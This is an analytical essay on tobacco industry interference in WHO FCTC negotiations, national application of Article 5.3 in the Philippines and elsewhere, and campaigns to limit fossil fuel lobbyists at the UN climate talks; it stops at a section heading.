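COP11 met in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025, with 160 Parties and more than 1,600 registrations. A month earlier, Andrew Black, the acting head of the Secretariat, had warned of tactics ranging from lobbying to "outright attempts to manipulate delegations". SEATCA, the Southeast Asian alliance, republished his statement as *Tobacco industry targets WHO FCTC COP and MOP negotiations*. The Parties adopted no new rules in response. WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025) lists 14 decisions by title. Two concern the admission and review of observers, but none is devoted to Article 5.3 or concerns the choice of delegates.

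On tobacco itself, the Parties called for stronger action on liability and environmental harm, and asked for a ban on tobacco and e-cigarettes on all UN premises. They could not agree to ban plastic cigarette filters or regulate the disclosure of tobacco products' contents. The longest argument was over e-cigarettes and other new nicotine products. Brazil wanted Parties to do more against nicotine addiction. Saint Kitts and Nevis offered a rival text, which *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) described as closer to the industry's view. After many hours, the Parties postponed the question to COP12, which will meet in Yerevan, Armenia, in 2027.

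Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a public health organisation, told Sassmannshausen that the make-up of the delegations was "a bit out of control". Black promised to use the existing guidelines, which had been in force for 17 years, to prevent undue interference before COP12. The COP does not meet in 2026, so any tighter rule for delegations will have to wait for COP12 in Yerevan or come from governments acting on their own.

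The Framework Convention Alliance, now called the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control (GATC), still gives out Orchid and Dirty Ashtray awards during each session. Saint Kitts and Nevis received a Dirty Ashtray for its proposal. So did every Party that had claimed a draft on 16 "forward-looking" measures would create new obligations, when the text only invited Parties to consider them, according to Tobacco Reporter's *‘Forward-Looking Measures’ Spark Tension at COP11*. Any delegate could see from the draft that those Parties had misread it. The award to New Zealand was much more contentious.

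### New Zealand's Dirty Ashtray and Mexico's Orchid

In 2022 New Zealand's parliament passed a law to remove most of the nicotine from cigarettes, close most of the shops that sold them and permanently bar sales to anyone born after 2008. A new coalition government repealed it in February 2024, before the law's main measures had taken effect. In its citation, which the University of Otago published, the GATC accused New Zealand of presenting its current plan as a success after reversing these reforms, and of sabotaging Māori hopes for a tobacco-free future. It also cited "alarming" rates of vaping among the young and New Zealand's fall from 2nd to 53rd place on the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which ranks countries by how well they resist the industry.

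Mexico won the Orchid Award on 18 November for a speech in which its delegate called the industry the biggest obstacle to progress and urged the meeting to stop debating commas and semantics. ASH's *Mexico Wins Orchid Award from Global Alliance for Tobacco Control* (2025) reprints the speech.

Critics immediately compared the two countries' smoking rates, which Tobacco Reporter's *GATC Awards at COP11 Draw Criticism* put at 6.8% in New Zealand and 15.4% in Mexico. New Zealand also has plain packaging and some of the most expensive cigarettes in the world. According to TobaccoTactics, several of these critics have received tobacco money, either directly or through an intermediary.

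| Critic | Argument | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Snowdon, Institute of Economic Affairs (a British think tank) | New Zealand cut smoking in a way that the GATC's donor dislikes | Tobacco companies have funded the institute |
| Clearing the Air (a website) | Youth vaping in New Zealand has fallen three years running | Supported by the Consumer Choice Center, which has received tobacco industry money |
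| Coalition of Asia Pacific Tobacco Harm Reduction Advocates (CAPHRA) | The award is "ideological obstruction" | Describes itself as unfunded and free of commercial ties |
| Copwatch (a blog) | The GATC was bound to punish a country that promotes vaping | Names neither its authors nor its funders |

The smoking rates are a fair challenge, whoever raises them. If the purpose of tobacco control is to reduce smoking, a country where few people smoke has done something right, and the GATC's citation does not mention the rate. CAPHRA also cites Ruth Bonita, an emeritus professor, who credits vaping with helping people to quit and narrowing the gap between Māori and other New Zealanders.

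But the rate is little evidence of the repeal's effect, because it reflects decades of taxes, advertising bans and health campaigns, and more recently vaping, whereas the repealed measures had barely begun. Smoking could be falling quickly and still have fallen faster under the old law. Mary Assunta, the index's principal author, made this argument in the university's statement, pointing to predictions of "large, rapid and equitable" declines, which New Zealand will now never test. The comparison with Mexico may also be less stark than it looks, because New Zealand's headline figure normally counts only people who smoke every day.

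The charge of industry influence is the weakest part of the GATC's case. Its criteria cover governments that adopt policies in collaboration with the tobacco industry, but the GATC did not accuse New Zealand of that in its citation. It relied on the index, which is not fully independent evidence because Assunta once chaired the alliance that became the GATC. It added that the industry is using the repeal to promote bad policy elsewhere, which a government cannot prevent. The GATC would have had a stronger case if it had criticised only the repeal.

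CAPHRA's complaint that Mexico won the Orchid for rhetoric is correct, since the citation praises a statement. A campaign group may reasonably reward a delegate for speaking up in a meeting where others are obstructing. But setting the two awards side by side can cause confusion, because New Zealand's was for a national policy and Mexico's was for a brief statement. New Zealand's award did help critics at home. The Otago researcher Janet Hoek said that the country's "national shame" was now playing out on an international stage. Campaigners had also tried to use events in Geneva to influence domestic politics in Japan.

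### Who counts as the industry?

The dispute over New Zealand is about both whether vaping helps or harms and who may take part in that argument. Vapers' groups say the Parties exclude the people most affected by their decisions. The pro-vaping outlet Vaping Post claims that nearly half of the civil society delegates at COP11 had ties to organisations funded by Michael Bloomberg, the American billionaire, while independent researchers had to stay outside. Tobacco Reporter adds that Bloomberg's foundation finances the interference index.

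PMI's money creates a different conflict of interest from Bloomberg's, because PMI's profits depend directly on how governments treat its cigarettes and heated tobacco, while Bloomberg's foundation earns nothing when a country bans a product. Still, a single large donor can narrow the range of opinion in a field, and observers who are confident of their independence lose little by declaring their funding.

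The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was a harder case than the cigarette makers because it was formally a separate charity. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* (Watts and Freeman, 2019) describes how Derek Yach, formerly of WHO, launched it in 2017 to help end smoking, with nearly US$1 billion over 12 years from PMI alone. WHO refused to work with it. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and has since supported groups that criticise the COP. One of these groups publishes the Global State of Tobacco Harm Reduction's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC* (2025), a briefing on COP11 for advocates of vaping and similar products. An organisation that depends on a PMI-funded foundation is two steps from PMI, but it would probably not exist in the same form without PMI's money, so treating it as part of the industry is justified, at least when deciding whether to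 grant it a seat.

The Parties have also widened the rule beyond tobacco. The Secretariat now checks applicants for commercial interests in e-cigarettes as well as ties to the tobacco industry, although the treaty defines that industry by its tobacco products. A firm that sells only e-cigarettes, like a maker of heated tobacco, gains both when smokers switch to its products and when teenagers who never smoked take them up. Its interest in teenage customers is reason enough to deny it a seat, though the guidelines' claim of an "irreconcilable" conflict fits such a firm less well.

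CAPHRA is the most difficult example. It denies having industry funding, and TobaccoTactics, which documents such funding in detail for other groups, does not contradict it. During COP11, however, CAPHRA ran a day of events at a rival conference in Geneva organised by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American lobby group that Sassmannshausen calls industry-aligned. Sharing a platform is a reason to ask questions, but it does not show who funds CAPHRA or decides what it says.

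The written criteria do not help much with such cases. An NGO fails if it "has accepted funding", with no minimum amount or time limit, so a small grant from 20 years ago could count as much as full dependence today. Individual researchers face a similar problem outside the formal process. Just before COP11, The Examination, a news organisation funded by Bloomberg according to Vaping Post, ran a long article about an old consulting fee paid to the harm-reduction scientist Konstantinos Farsalinos. A cut-off of, say, five or ten years, combined with full disclosure of older payments, would still exclude every group that now depends on tobacco money, but would give groups that have given it up a way back in.

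## National practice: the Philippines and the record across countries

How a government behaves at the COP depends largely on choices it makes at home, such as which ministry leads the delegation and which companies officials may meet. The Philippines was the first country to adopt a national policy on Article 5.3, yet its law still gives the tobacco industry a seat on the committee that regulates tobacco.

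### A seat for the industry and a rule against meeting it

Farmers in northern Luzon grow tobacco, and since 1987 the Philippines has had an agency for the crop, the National Tobacco Administration (NTA), attached to the Department of Agriculture. Its mandate is to improve the lives of tobacco farmers and promote the growth of the tobacco industry. An NTA official who argues against a tobacco control measure is therefore doing their job, even if no tobacco company has asked them to.

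The industry's seat comes from the Tobacco Regulation Act of 2003, which Congress passed two years before the Philippines joined the treaty. The act set up an Inter-Agency Committee on Tobacco and reserved one place for a nominee of the industry's associations. The Philippine Tobacco Institute fills it, according to the *2025 Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025) by HealthJustice, a Philippine health law group. The seat is valuable because the committee is the main regulator of tobacco products. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case between the Department of Health and Philip Morris's Philippine company, that the committee, not the department, had primary jurisdiction over sales promotions.

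On 24 June 2010 the Department of Health and the Civil Service Commission, an independent body that oversees government personnel, issued a joint circular based closely on the Article 5.3 guidelines. It turned their "strictly necessary" test into a rule of conduct for officials, with administrative sanctions for breaking it. Because the commission signed it, the circular also applied to officials outside the health department. According to Sy, more than 70 national and local bodies, including the departments of education and foreign affairs and the tax bureau, have since issued their own orders to carry it out.

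The circular had some early success outside the health sector. By 2012 the Bureau of Customs had refused to renew a partnership agreement with Philip Morris because of the circular (HealthJustice, 2012). The social welfare department, which coordinates donations to government agencies, turned down tobacco industry money for years, even after natural disasters. During the Covid-19 pandemic the health department also refused industry donations and made all donors declare their interests.

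But a circular cannot override an act of Congress. Although the guidelines advise governments to keep the industry off such committees, the Philippine committee has kept its industry member for as long as the circular has been in force.

### From a Dirty Ashtray to two Orchids

The Philippines received its first Dirty Ashtray at COP4 in Uruguay, five months after the circular. The Department of Trade and Industry led that delegation, and campaigners accused it of repeating the industry's positions. The circular did not prevent this because it limited officials' contact with companies but did not determine who would speak for the country abroad.

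| Session | Award | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| COP4, 2010 | Dirty Ashtray | Led by the trade department |
| COP5, 2012 | Orchid | NTA left out |
| COP6, 2014 | Orchid, shared with Malaysia | Led by the head of the state health insurer, with health, finance and agriculture officials |
| COP9, 2021 | Dirty Ashtray on the first day | Ten co-heads, with the NTA among the alternates |
| COP10, 2024 | Dirty Ashtray, the country's fifth | 34 people |
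| COP11, 2025 | None reported by 21 November | 23 people, led by an ambassador with a health undersecretary as deputy |

Early in 2012, Corporate Accountability gave the Inter-Agency Committee its Marlboro Man award because the tobacco industry had a seat on the committee. That November, the government left the National Tobacco Administration out of its delegation to COP5, and the Framework Convention Alliance gave it an Orchid award for the decision.

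This is better evidence for shaming than anything in the Japanese or German cases. Within two years, the government changed the kind of conduct that campaigners had criticised. Benigno Aquino was president at both sessions, so a change of president cannot explain it. However, his government was also fighting for a large increase in tobacco taxes, which Congress passed the following month. That gave it good reason to leave the tobacco agency out of its delegation whether or not anyone had shamed it. HealthJustice thanked the president, the health department and the Civil Service Commission for the decision, but quoted no official who attributed it to the awards. The committee seat that the Marlboro Man award had targeted remained in place.

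The FCA gave the Philippines the 2014 Orchid for defending tobacco regulation in trade and investment agreements. According to HealthJustice (2014), the Philippines had supported strong proposals from Malaysia and Thailand against resistance from other countries. PMI's Koddermann claimed the resulting decision on trade as the company's main success in Moscow. The Philippines may well have argued hard for a text that others then weakened, in which case it won the award for its effort rather than the result. Its delegation included the finance and agriculture departments, so a government could evidently please the campaigners without leaving out its economic ministries.

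### The return of the tobacco agency

The NTA had rejoined the delegation by COP9 in 2021. The health secretary was one of its ten co-heads, alongside officials from trade, agriculture and finance and a congressman from a tobacco-growing province. The foreign secretary submitted a statement that promoted electronic smoking devices and called for including all stakeholders, according to SEATCA's *Philippine delegation earns second Dirty Ashtray award for supporting tobacco industry interests*. The delegation received its second Dirty Ashtray award at the end of the first day, for repeated interventions that delayed adoption of the agenda.

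In July 2022 a law on vaping products took effect without the president's signature and over the health department's objections. It lowered the minimum age for buying them from 21 to 18 and moved the main responsibility for regulating them from the Food and Drug Administration to the trade department, which had led the delegation at COP4. The circular still applies to the trade department's officials, but the department's main purpose is to help businesses grow.

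The Philippines received its fifth Dirty Ashtray at COP10 in Panama, for "brazen use of tobacco industry tactics to dispute and delay" (Jaymalin 2024, *For 5th time, Philippines gets 'Dirty Ashtray' award*). Campaigners can give the award every day, and all five came from three sessions, so the count may suggest a longer record of obstruction than there was. But in Panama, according to the Inquirer, the Philippines joined a minority that blocked an expert group on the contents and emissions of tobacco products, and the Parties had to put the subject off until COP11.

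Hubert Guevara, who led the delegation, denied the award's charge, telling a Senate inquiry that "nothing could be farther from the truth" (Manila Bulletin's *PH team to WHO confab lauded for collaborative approach*). The delegation's supporters pointed to a message of thanks from Nuntavarn Vichit-Vadakan, who had chaired one of the committees, but the message was about a single agenda item, not the award (Inquirer's *Committee A chair hails PH’s ‘collaborative spirit’ at COP10*). A better defence would have been that a country with many tobacco farmers has its own reasons to oppose a measure, as Japan did.

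The award caused trouble for the government at home. Senator Pia Cayetano called it "a great embarrassment" in a speech reproduced in the Senate of the Philippines' *Pia dismayed over 5th Dirty Ashtray award received by the Philippines* (2024). At the inquiry, she asked why the country had sent the largest delegation to Panama, bigger than China's or Russia's. Mary Assunta testified that the government had not let the health department lead.

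The next delegation was a third smaller. Its deputy head was a health undersecretary, though former health and education secretaries had asked for the health department to lead it. Cruz reported that officials friendly to the industry dominated the delegation, which is probably an overstatement. Two of its advisers had been senior NTA officials, but at least nine of the 23 people on the published list appear to have come from the health department.

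Four days before the session opened, an alliance of 39 members of Congress from tobacco-growing regions asked the delegation in a letter to oppose the "forward-looking" measures. *'Solid North' lawmakers press PH delegation to COP11* (Cruz, 2025) reports that officials from agriculture, trade and local government also opposed the measures, and that there were tense moments within the delegation. In public the ambassador said only that the measures were voluntary and should complement the treaty, which was accurate. The Senate inquiry is a plausible reason for this more careful conduct, but the delegation also had a new leader, and nobody has publicly explained the change.

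### Three mobile clinics

The circular was losing force at home. Philip Morris's Philippine company offered the government three mobile clinics, and in May 2024 the social welfare department asked the Department of Justice whether it could accept them. The justice department replied in July that the circular applied to government officials but not to agencies, so an agency could accept a donation that its staff had to refuse. In early 2025 the president's office publicly accepted the clinics and received the company's executives at the palace for photographs.

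The Bureau of Customs also changed course. Some years after it refused to renew its agreement with Philip Morris, its commissioner met the company's executives to affirm their collaboration against smuggling. Regulation can require meetings about smuggling, but HealthJustice found no public disclosure of this one.

The circular worked best when officials had no strong reason to deal with the industry and could cite a rule when declining an offer. It helped much less when Congress or the president wanted something different. In the 2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, where a lower score is better, the Philippines scores 9 out of 30 for its preventive rules, tied for seventh best among 100 countries. For industry participation in policymaking, it scores 20 out of 20, tied with China for the worst score.

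The strength of the country's policies does not correspond closely to the rule either. The Philippines adopted two strong measures, the 2012 tax increase and the 2014 picture warnings, while the industry had its seat on the committee, and it adopted a weak vaping law 12 years after the circular. Without the circular, the tax might have been lower or the vaping law even weaker, but one country's history is not enough to tell.

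### How widely governments apply the rule

Whether governments follow the Article 5.3 guidelines is easy to confuse with whether following them produces stronger tobacco policy or less smoking. There is a fair amount of evidence on the first question.

The most systematic study of compliance is now about ten years old. In *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017) compared the rules of 155 Parties with 24 of the guidelines' more specific recommendations. They used the Parties' own reports, national laws and World Bank data on conflicts of interest. They also emailed the 104 governments that had reported taking action, and 15 answered. They gave each Party a point for every recommendation it had wholly or partly carried out by January 2015.

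On average, the Parties had implemented 16% of the 24 recommendations. Of the 128 Parties that had implemented any, 83% had introduced fewer than eight, and only eight Parties had introduced more than half. Most of the measures were general rules against corruption, such as limits on gifts to officials, rather than responses to the treaty, and many had large gaps. Of the 61 Parties with general bans on gifts, 27 did not apply them to the head of state. Georgia let officials accept gifts worth up to 5% of their annual income.

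These figures could be too low, since some ministries turn companies away by habit, without a written rule, and Fooks and colleagues received few replies to their emails. But they also gave full credit for partial measures, which raises the figures. Neither problem seems large enough to make 16% a sign of good compliance.

Governments' own reports give a more favorable picture. In the treaty's 2021 progress report, 73% of Parties said they had recently adopted or implemented "some measures", almost the same share as in the previous report. The two pictures can both be accurate, because a country that bans gifts but lets executives help draft its tobacco law has taken "some measures".

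The most recent figures are from the Interference Index. SEATCA designed the original for Southeast Asia in 2014, and the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control, a campaign and research group in Bangkok, now produces the worldwide version with money from Bloomberg's and Gates's foundations. Civil society groups score their own countries on 20 questions, most of them from 0 to 5, using only public information. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) reports that of the 90 countries also covered in 2023, 46 had worse scores, 34 had better ones and 10 had not changed. The Philippines' score worsened from 60 to 70. The evidence covers April 2023 to March 2025.

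The Index is a useful catalogue of incidents, but small differences in the scores mean little. A zero can mean that nobody found any evidence, which favours countries where little information becomes public. Brunei, which has the best score (14), has a strict government circular but is an absolute monarchy with a tightly controlled press. Uruguay's score worsened the most in 2023 and improved the most in 2025, partly because the reviewers found no meetings between officials and companies this time. In the Philippine report, HealthJustice lists several undisclosed meetings but gives the country a nearly perfect 1 on disclosure, perhaps because the Philippine circular requires officials to disclose such meetings.

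Writing the rule into law does not guarantee compliance either. Nine countries have now put Article 5.3 into their tobacco laws, most recently Peru in November 2024. Uganda did so in 2015. Its law sets a prison term of up to five years for breaching the conflict-of-interest provisions and requires officials to wait two years before joining a tobacco company. Ten years later the government was still drafting the detailed regulations on contact with the industry. In April 2025 a parliamentary committee invited BAT's Ugandan company to give its views on tobacco taxes.

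Sy's handbook contains many other national rules and sensibly advises that a rule needs an authority in charge, a defined violation, a penalty and some way to complain. France pays an independent anti-smoking organisation that can take companies to court, so enforcement there does not depend entirely on officials reporting their colleagues. But Sy collected rules that governments had adopted, and adoption is not evidence that officials obey them.

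### Why compliance stops at the health ministry

Health ministries usually write the rules, and many can bind only their own staff. Fooks and colleagues found that only two of the formal rules against accepting the industry's help with legislation explicitly covered other ministries. Latvia banned the industry from its committee on smoking, but someone with links to Philip Morris reportedly worked on tax policy in the finance ministry.

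Other ministries also have different jobs. BusinessWorld's *At COP11, the Philippines must promote health* (2025) put the country's tobacco tax revenue at about 150 billion pesos a year and the economic cost of tobacco use at 263 billion. The country as a whole loses from this, but the treasury receives all of the tax while families, employers and hospitals bear much of the cost, so a finance official can see tobacco as a source of income.

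*Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) introduces a set of research papers that include interviews with officials in several countries. In Uganda, officials outside the health ministry widely regarded Article 5.3 as that ministry's business, as the title of Male, Ralston and Nyamurungi's *‘That is a Ministry of Health thing’* (2022) suggests. Ethiopian officials were used to consulting any business that a policy would affect, and the state had once owned the tobacco monopoly. Indian law requires large companies to spend money on social projects, so a district official who turns down a cigarette company's project is refusing spending that national law requires.

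Sometimes ministry officials also sit on a tobacco company's board. In April 2020, during a Covid-19 lockdown in Bangladesh, BAT's local company asked in a letter for cigarette production and distribution to continue. Shortly afterwards, the top civil servant at the industries ministry, who was also on the company's board, ordered officials to keep both going. The civil servant's successor at the ministry joined the board the month after taking office, according to Abdullah, Wagner-Rizvi and Huque, in *‘A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’* (2022). More training on Article 5.3 would not have solved this problem, because the state had placed its own officials on the company's board.

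Ralston and colleagues describe the general situation as a three-part paradox. Campaigners treat Article 5.3 as central to the treaty, yet WHO left it out of its 2008 package of the most effective measures against smoking. Advocates in other fields cite it as a model, despite limited evidence that it works nationally. People in tobacco control think it should be simple to apply, while officials elsewhere find that it conflicts with their ordinary duty to work with business. Ralston and colleagues also point out that the norm has spread more successfully than the practice. Many officials now accept that tobacco companies' interests conflict with public health, but far fewer have a procedure for dealing with the companies.

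Parliaments are an even larger gap. Canada's guidance covers about 350,000 federal officials but no members of parliament, and the Dutch rules also omit them. In Slovenia, 38 legislators proposed delaying plain cigarette packs by three years and copied lobbyists' justifications into the bill's explanatory notes. Malaysia's parliament dropped a ban on tobacco sales to anyone born in 2007 or later, and the deputy health minister admitted that the industry had successfully lobbied for its removal.

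WHO's *One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses* (2026) similarly concludes that Article 5.3 is weakest when it stays within the health sector, and that parliament is the industry's most persistent way in. The paper draws on only six interviews, all with advocates of the rule, so it mostly shows that advocates in different regions see the same problem. Extending the rule to parliaments would be harder to justify than extending it to another ministry, because legislators represent voters, including tobacco farmers and cigarette workers, and a duty not to meet some of them would interfere with that. Requiring legislators to disclose their meetings and identify any text a lobbyist wrote would be easier to defend, and would have exposed the Slovenian case sooner.

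### Does applying the rule change policy or smoking?

The closest thing to a direct inquiry concerns the whole treaty. *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control* (Craig, Fong and colleagues, 2019) describes an expert group's visits to 12 countries, where it interviewed 350 people, 217 of them from governments. The experts asked whether each country would have adopted its measures without the treaty, and if so, whether as quickly or as strictly. In every country, interviewees credited the treaty with speeding up tobacco control. In the Philippines, they said it played a large part in the campaign to strengthen the weak 2003 law. That campaign led to advertising bans in 2007 and 2008, picture warnings and higher taxes.

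These answers are informed opinions about what would have happened without the treaty, and many of the people interviewed had worked on the policies they credited to it. The countries had volunteered, and the organisers preferred those that already had measures to discuss. The effect of Article 5.3 is also hard to separate from the effects of the treaty's deadlines, model policies and international support. The Philippine advertising bans came before the 2010 circular, so they cannot be a result of it.

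Britain is the usual example of success. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* calls Article 5.3 an "essential foundation" and notes that Britain has some of the most advanced tobacco policies and some of the best compliance with the article. But a government determined to reduce smoking will probably tax cigarettes heavily and limit its contact with tobacco companies, even if neither policy causes the other.

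Britain's record over time also fits the theory poorly. According to Tobacco Tactics' *UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, Britain's interference score worsened from 26 in the 2019 Index to 45 in 2025. In those years the government proposed banning tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards. The comparison is rough because the questionnaire has changed, but it suggests that a country can strengthen its tobacco policy while its protection from the industry seems to weaken.

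Checking whether countries with better Index scores also have stricter tobacco laws would be a partly circular test of the theory, because the scores already reflect those laws to some extent. New Zealand's score worsened by 34 points, the largest change of any country, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) lists the repeal of its smokefree generation law among the main reasons. The Maldives' score improved partly because the country banned e-cigarettes.

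The Dominican Republic, Switzerland and the United States have the three worst scores, and none of them is a Party to the treaty. This could mean that joining helps, or equally that countries where tobacco companies are powerful do not join. Several of the largest tobacco companies have headquarters in Switzerland, for example.

*Advocacy counterstrategies to tobacco industry interference in policymaking* (Matthes, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 studies of how civil society groups fight the industry's influence. The most common method, reported in 22 of the studies, was to expose what the companies were doing. Some studies recorded an immediate result, such as an official returning a donation, but the longer-term effects remained "largely underexplored".

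A better study is possible because governments have adopted the rule at different times. Indian states and districts have introduced their own versions, so researchers could measure local enforcement before and after each one and compare the change with that in places without a rule. The outcomes should not depend on the rule itself; one example is how often inspectors fine shops for selling to children. Researchers would still learn more about enforcement than about national laws and taxes, which district officials do not set.

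The evidence on smoking is weaker still, since none of these studies estimates how much applying Article 5.3 reduces smoking. The rule could do so only indirectly, by helping a government pass or enforce other measures, such as a higher tax, and smoking rates also depend on incomes, fashion and vaping. There is good reason to think that the companies' lobbying sometimes weakens tobacco laws, as it did in Malaysia. But the lobbying there succeeded in parliament, where Article 5.3 rules are often weakest or absent, so this case is not evidence that the present rules would have prevented it.

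## Attempts to exclude the fossil fuel, alcohol and food industries

Campaigners want an equivalent of Article 5.3 for the fossil fuel, alcohol and food industries, although there is little evidence on how the article affects smoking. No group of states has yet agreed to one. Ralston and colleagues describe the FCTC as the only convention of its kind that explicitly tries to manage the risk from a named industry.

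### Ten years of argument at the climate talks

The most persistent attempt has been to exclude the fossil fuel industry from negotiations under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty on greenhouse gases. The treaty's governing meeting is also called a COP, and COP31 took place in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. Oil companies and their trade associations can attend as observers or as a government's guests.

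In May 2016 Ecuador insisted that the UN climate talks distinguish between different kinds of non-state participants. Corporate Accountability supported Ecuador with nearly the same argument it had used about cigarettes. It told delegates that sound climate policy must affect the fossil fuel industry's profits, which gives the industry a conflict of interest, and it asked for a process to identify and avoid such conflicts (reported by Third World Network, a research and advocacy group in Malaysia). In *Ensuring transparency balanced participation and ethical decision making in the UNFCCC*, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament went further and proposed a "firewall" copied from Article 5.3.

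| Session | For conflict-of-interest rules | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Ecuador, for a group of developing countries | United States, Australia | A workshop the next year |
| May 2017 | Ecuador, Uganda, Costa Rica, China | United States, Australia | An invitation to submit views on "openness, transparency and inclusiveness" |
| April–May 2018 | African Group, Ecuador, Cuba, El Salvador, Venezuela, China | United States, Norway, New Zealand, Australia | A note of the "diverse views", and more discussion in 2019 |

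Neither the 2017 nor the 2018 outcome contains the phrase "conflict of interest". Third World Network's *Attempts to block issue of ‘conflict of interest’ policy in UNFCCC* (2018) reports that the 2018 talks took eight hours and that the United States had a reference to the treaty's objective removed. Corporate Accountability wrote the account, so its description of the opponents is not neutral, but the adopted wording is as empty as the account claims.

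The opponents had a reasonable argument. Australia's ambassador, Patrick Suckling, told the 2017 session that business was driving the technology and investment needed to change the energy supply. Paula Caballero of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, warned that negotiators would be working in a "self-imposed bubble", since they would face the same interests again at home. Inside Climate News reported in *Fight Over Fossil Fuel Influence in Climate Talks Ends With Murky Compromise* that some advocacy groups also feared a rule might be used against them. Corporate Accountability's spokesman wanted to entirely exclude any industry with a financial interest in the outcome, which, read literally, would include makers of wind turbines. Ecuador took a more careful position in 2018, saying that business was important to the process, but only business committed to the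 treaty's aims.

The supporters included countries with something to lose, since Ecuador and Venezuela export oil and China has huge state energy companies. They may have had less to lose than it seems, though, because the debate was about non-state participants, and a state oil company can attend as part of its government's delegation.

Procedure also favoured the opponents. The tobacco Parties voted to clear the room in 2009, but the climate Parties have never agreed on a voting rule and still work under draft rules of procedure. A few governments can therefore block a decision indefinitely.

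The campaign has gained allies. In 2018 the Climate Action Network, the largest coalition of climate NGOs, was the only non-business civil society group in the room that did not ask for action on conflicts of interest. But its *CAN position on conflicts of interest* (2020) adopts WHO's corporate-duty argument about tobacco, that these companies must serve a private interest that contravenes the treaty's purpose. On 13 June 2026 the climate talks held their first open dialogue on integrity, including conflicts of interest, and campaigners reported wide agreement there that the problem needed attention (Demand Climate Justice's *SB64 Intervention*, 2026). Five days later the chair proposed draft conclusions, UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), whose 49 paragraphs do not mention conflicts of interest and treat the growing number of observers mainly as a logistical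 problem.

### Disclosure instead of exclusion

The climate talks have adopted disclosure. Since COP28 in 2023, the organisers have expected all participants to state their affiliations. From COP30 in 2025, observers can also name who is paying for their trip and declare that their participation fits the treaty's goals. Both steps are optional, but the published list of participants shows who declined, according to UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process*. The new questions do not apply to government delegates, so, as in the tobacco talks, NGOs without a vote face closer questioning than the people who make the decisions.

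Even the older rule on affiliations is weak in practice. The anti-corruption group Transparency International found that 19% of national delegates in Antalya had not disclosed their relationship to the body that nominated them, or 42% counting those who put down only "guest" (reported in Gulati, 2026, *COP31*).

Proper conflict-of-interest rules exist only for members of the climate treaty's technical committees, such as the body that supervises its carbon market. These members must disclose their interests and step aside from decisions that affect them. *Who controls COP30?* (2025), from the anti-corruption research centre U4, points out that these rules do not cover the lobbyists and negotiators at the COP itself, where governments take the major decisions.

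The European Commission went further at COP29 and COP30 by giving badges only to people representing EU institutions, which it could do without anyone else's consent. EU member states did not do the same, and Transparency International's *COP Talks* identified 63 delegates with fossil fuel links in nine of their delegations at COP30. The Commission's policy is the closest thing in the climate talks to Article 5.3, which also puts the duty on governments.

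### What the lobbyist counts measure

Most news reports about fossil fuel influence rely on counts by Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO), a coalition of campaign groups. Its researchers check every entry on the provisional list of participants, and fact-checkers verify the results. *KBPO's fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025) defines a fossil fuel lobbyist as any delegate who can "reasonably" be assumed to aim to influence policy in the industry's interests. In practice, this means anyone who declares a tie to a fossil fuel company or attends on the delegation of a qualifying company or trade association.

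| Meeting | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | 1,773 | Individuals |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | 1,602, about one in 25 participants | Individuals |
| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | 103, of which 60 are from the fossil fuel industry | Companies and associations with poor lobbying records |

The number of individuals fell between Baku and Belém, but Kick Big Polluters Out calculated that their share of all participants rose by 12%, because total attendance fell by a larger proportion. The figure for Antalya is not comparable with either.

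The method misses people who hide their affiliation, as well as banks and consultancies with clients in many industries. But it includes everyone on a qualifying association's delegation, whatever their own employer does. According to *Fossil fuel lobbyists outnumber all Cop30 delegations except Brazil, report says*, a Guardian report reposted by e-mc2.gr, 148 of the 1,602 in Belém came with the International Chamber of Commerce. Some of them may have had nothing to do with oil. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot track what anybody does at the meeting, so the counts are decent evidence of access but not of influence.

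For COP31, the coalition selected groups using the think tank InfluenceMap's scores of their lobbying. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) therefore lists Amazon and the bank BNP Paribas beside ExxonMobil. These groups brought roughly 500 people, well under 1% of the 92,000 registrations in Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026). The 31 who sat on official negotiating delegations probably matter more than the others, since they can enter meetings that observers cannot.

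Excluding companies based on their lobbying record would spare an energy company that supports climate policy, but it would also punish companies for the positions they take. Article 5.3 avoids this because it applies to tobacco companies whatever they argue.

Some evidence suggests that publicity has an effect. Sabido (2026), in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*, credits campaigners with the decline in the EU's lobbyists, but Sabido is also a campaigner. Italy, however, increased its fossil fuel representatives from 12 to 50, according to Anderson (2026), in *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations*. Australia, which had opposed a conflict-of-interest policy and was now presiding over the negotiations, brought 43 business delegates with fossil fuel links.

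Fossil fuels share two of tobacco's features. Burning them does damage in normal use, and researchers have documented the companies' long campaign to spread doubt about climate science. But the industry has far more economic leverage over governments than tobacco does, because a country can give up cigarettes without replacing them but needs another source of energy to give up fossil fuels. Many of the companies also have interests in both fossil fuels and their replacements. A utility, for example, may burn gas while building wind farms, and Transparency International found that most of the fossil-linked delegates from EU countries in Belém worked for utilities, finance and infrastructure firms rather than as oil and gas executives. Energy, finance and foreign ministries all have a say in climate policy, with no health ministry in charge, and some of them exist partly to keep fuel cheap.

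### WHO's two forbidden industries

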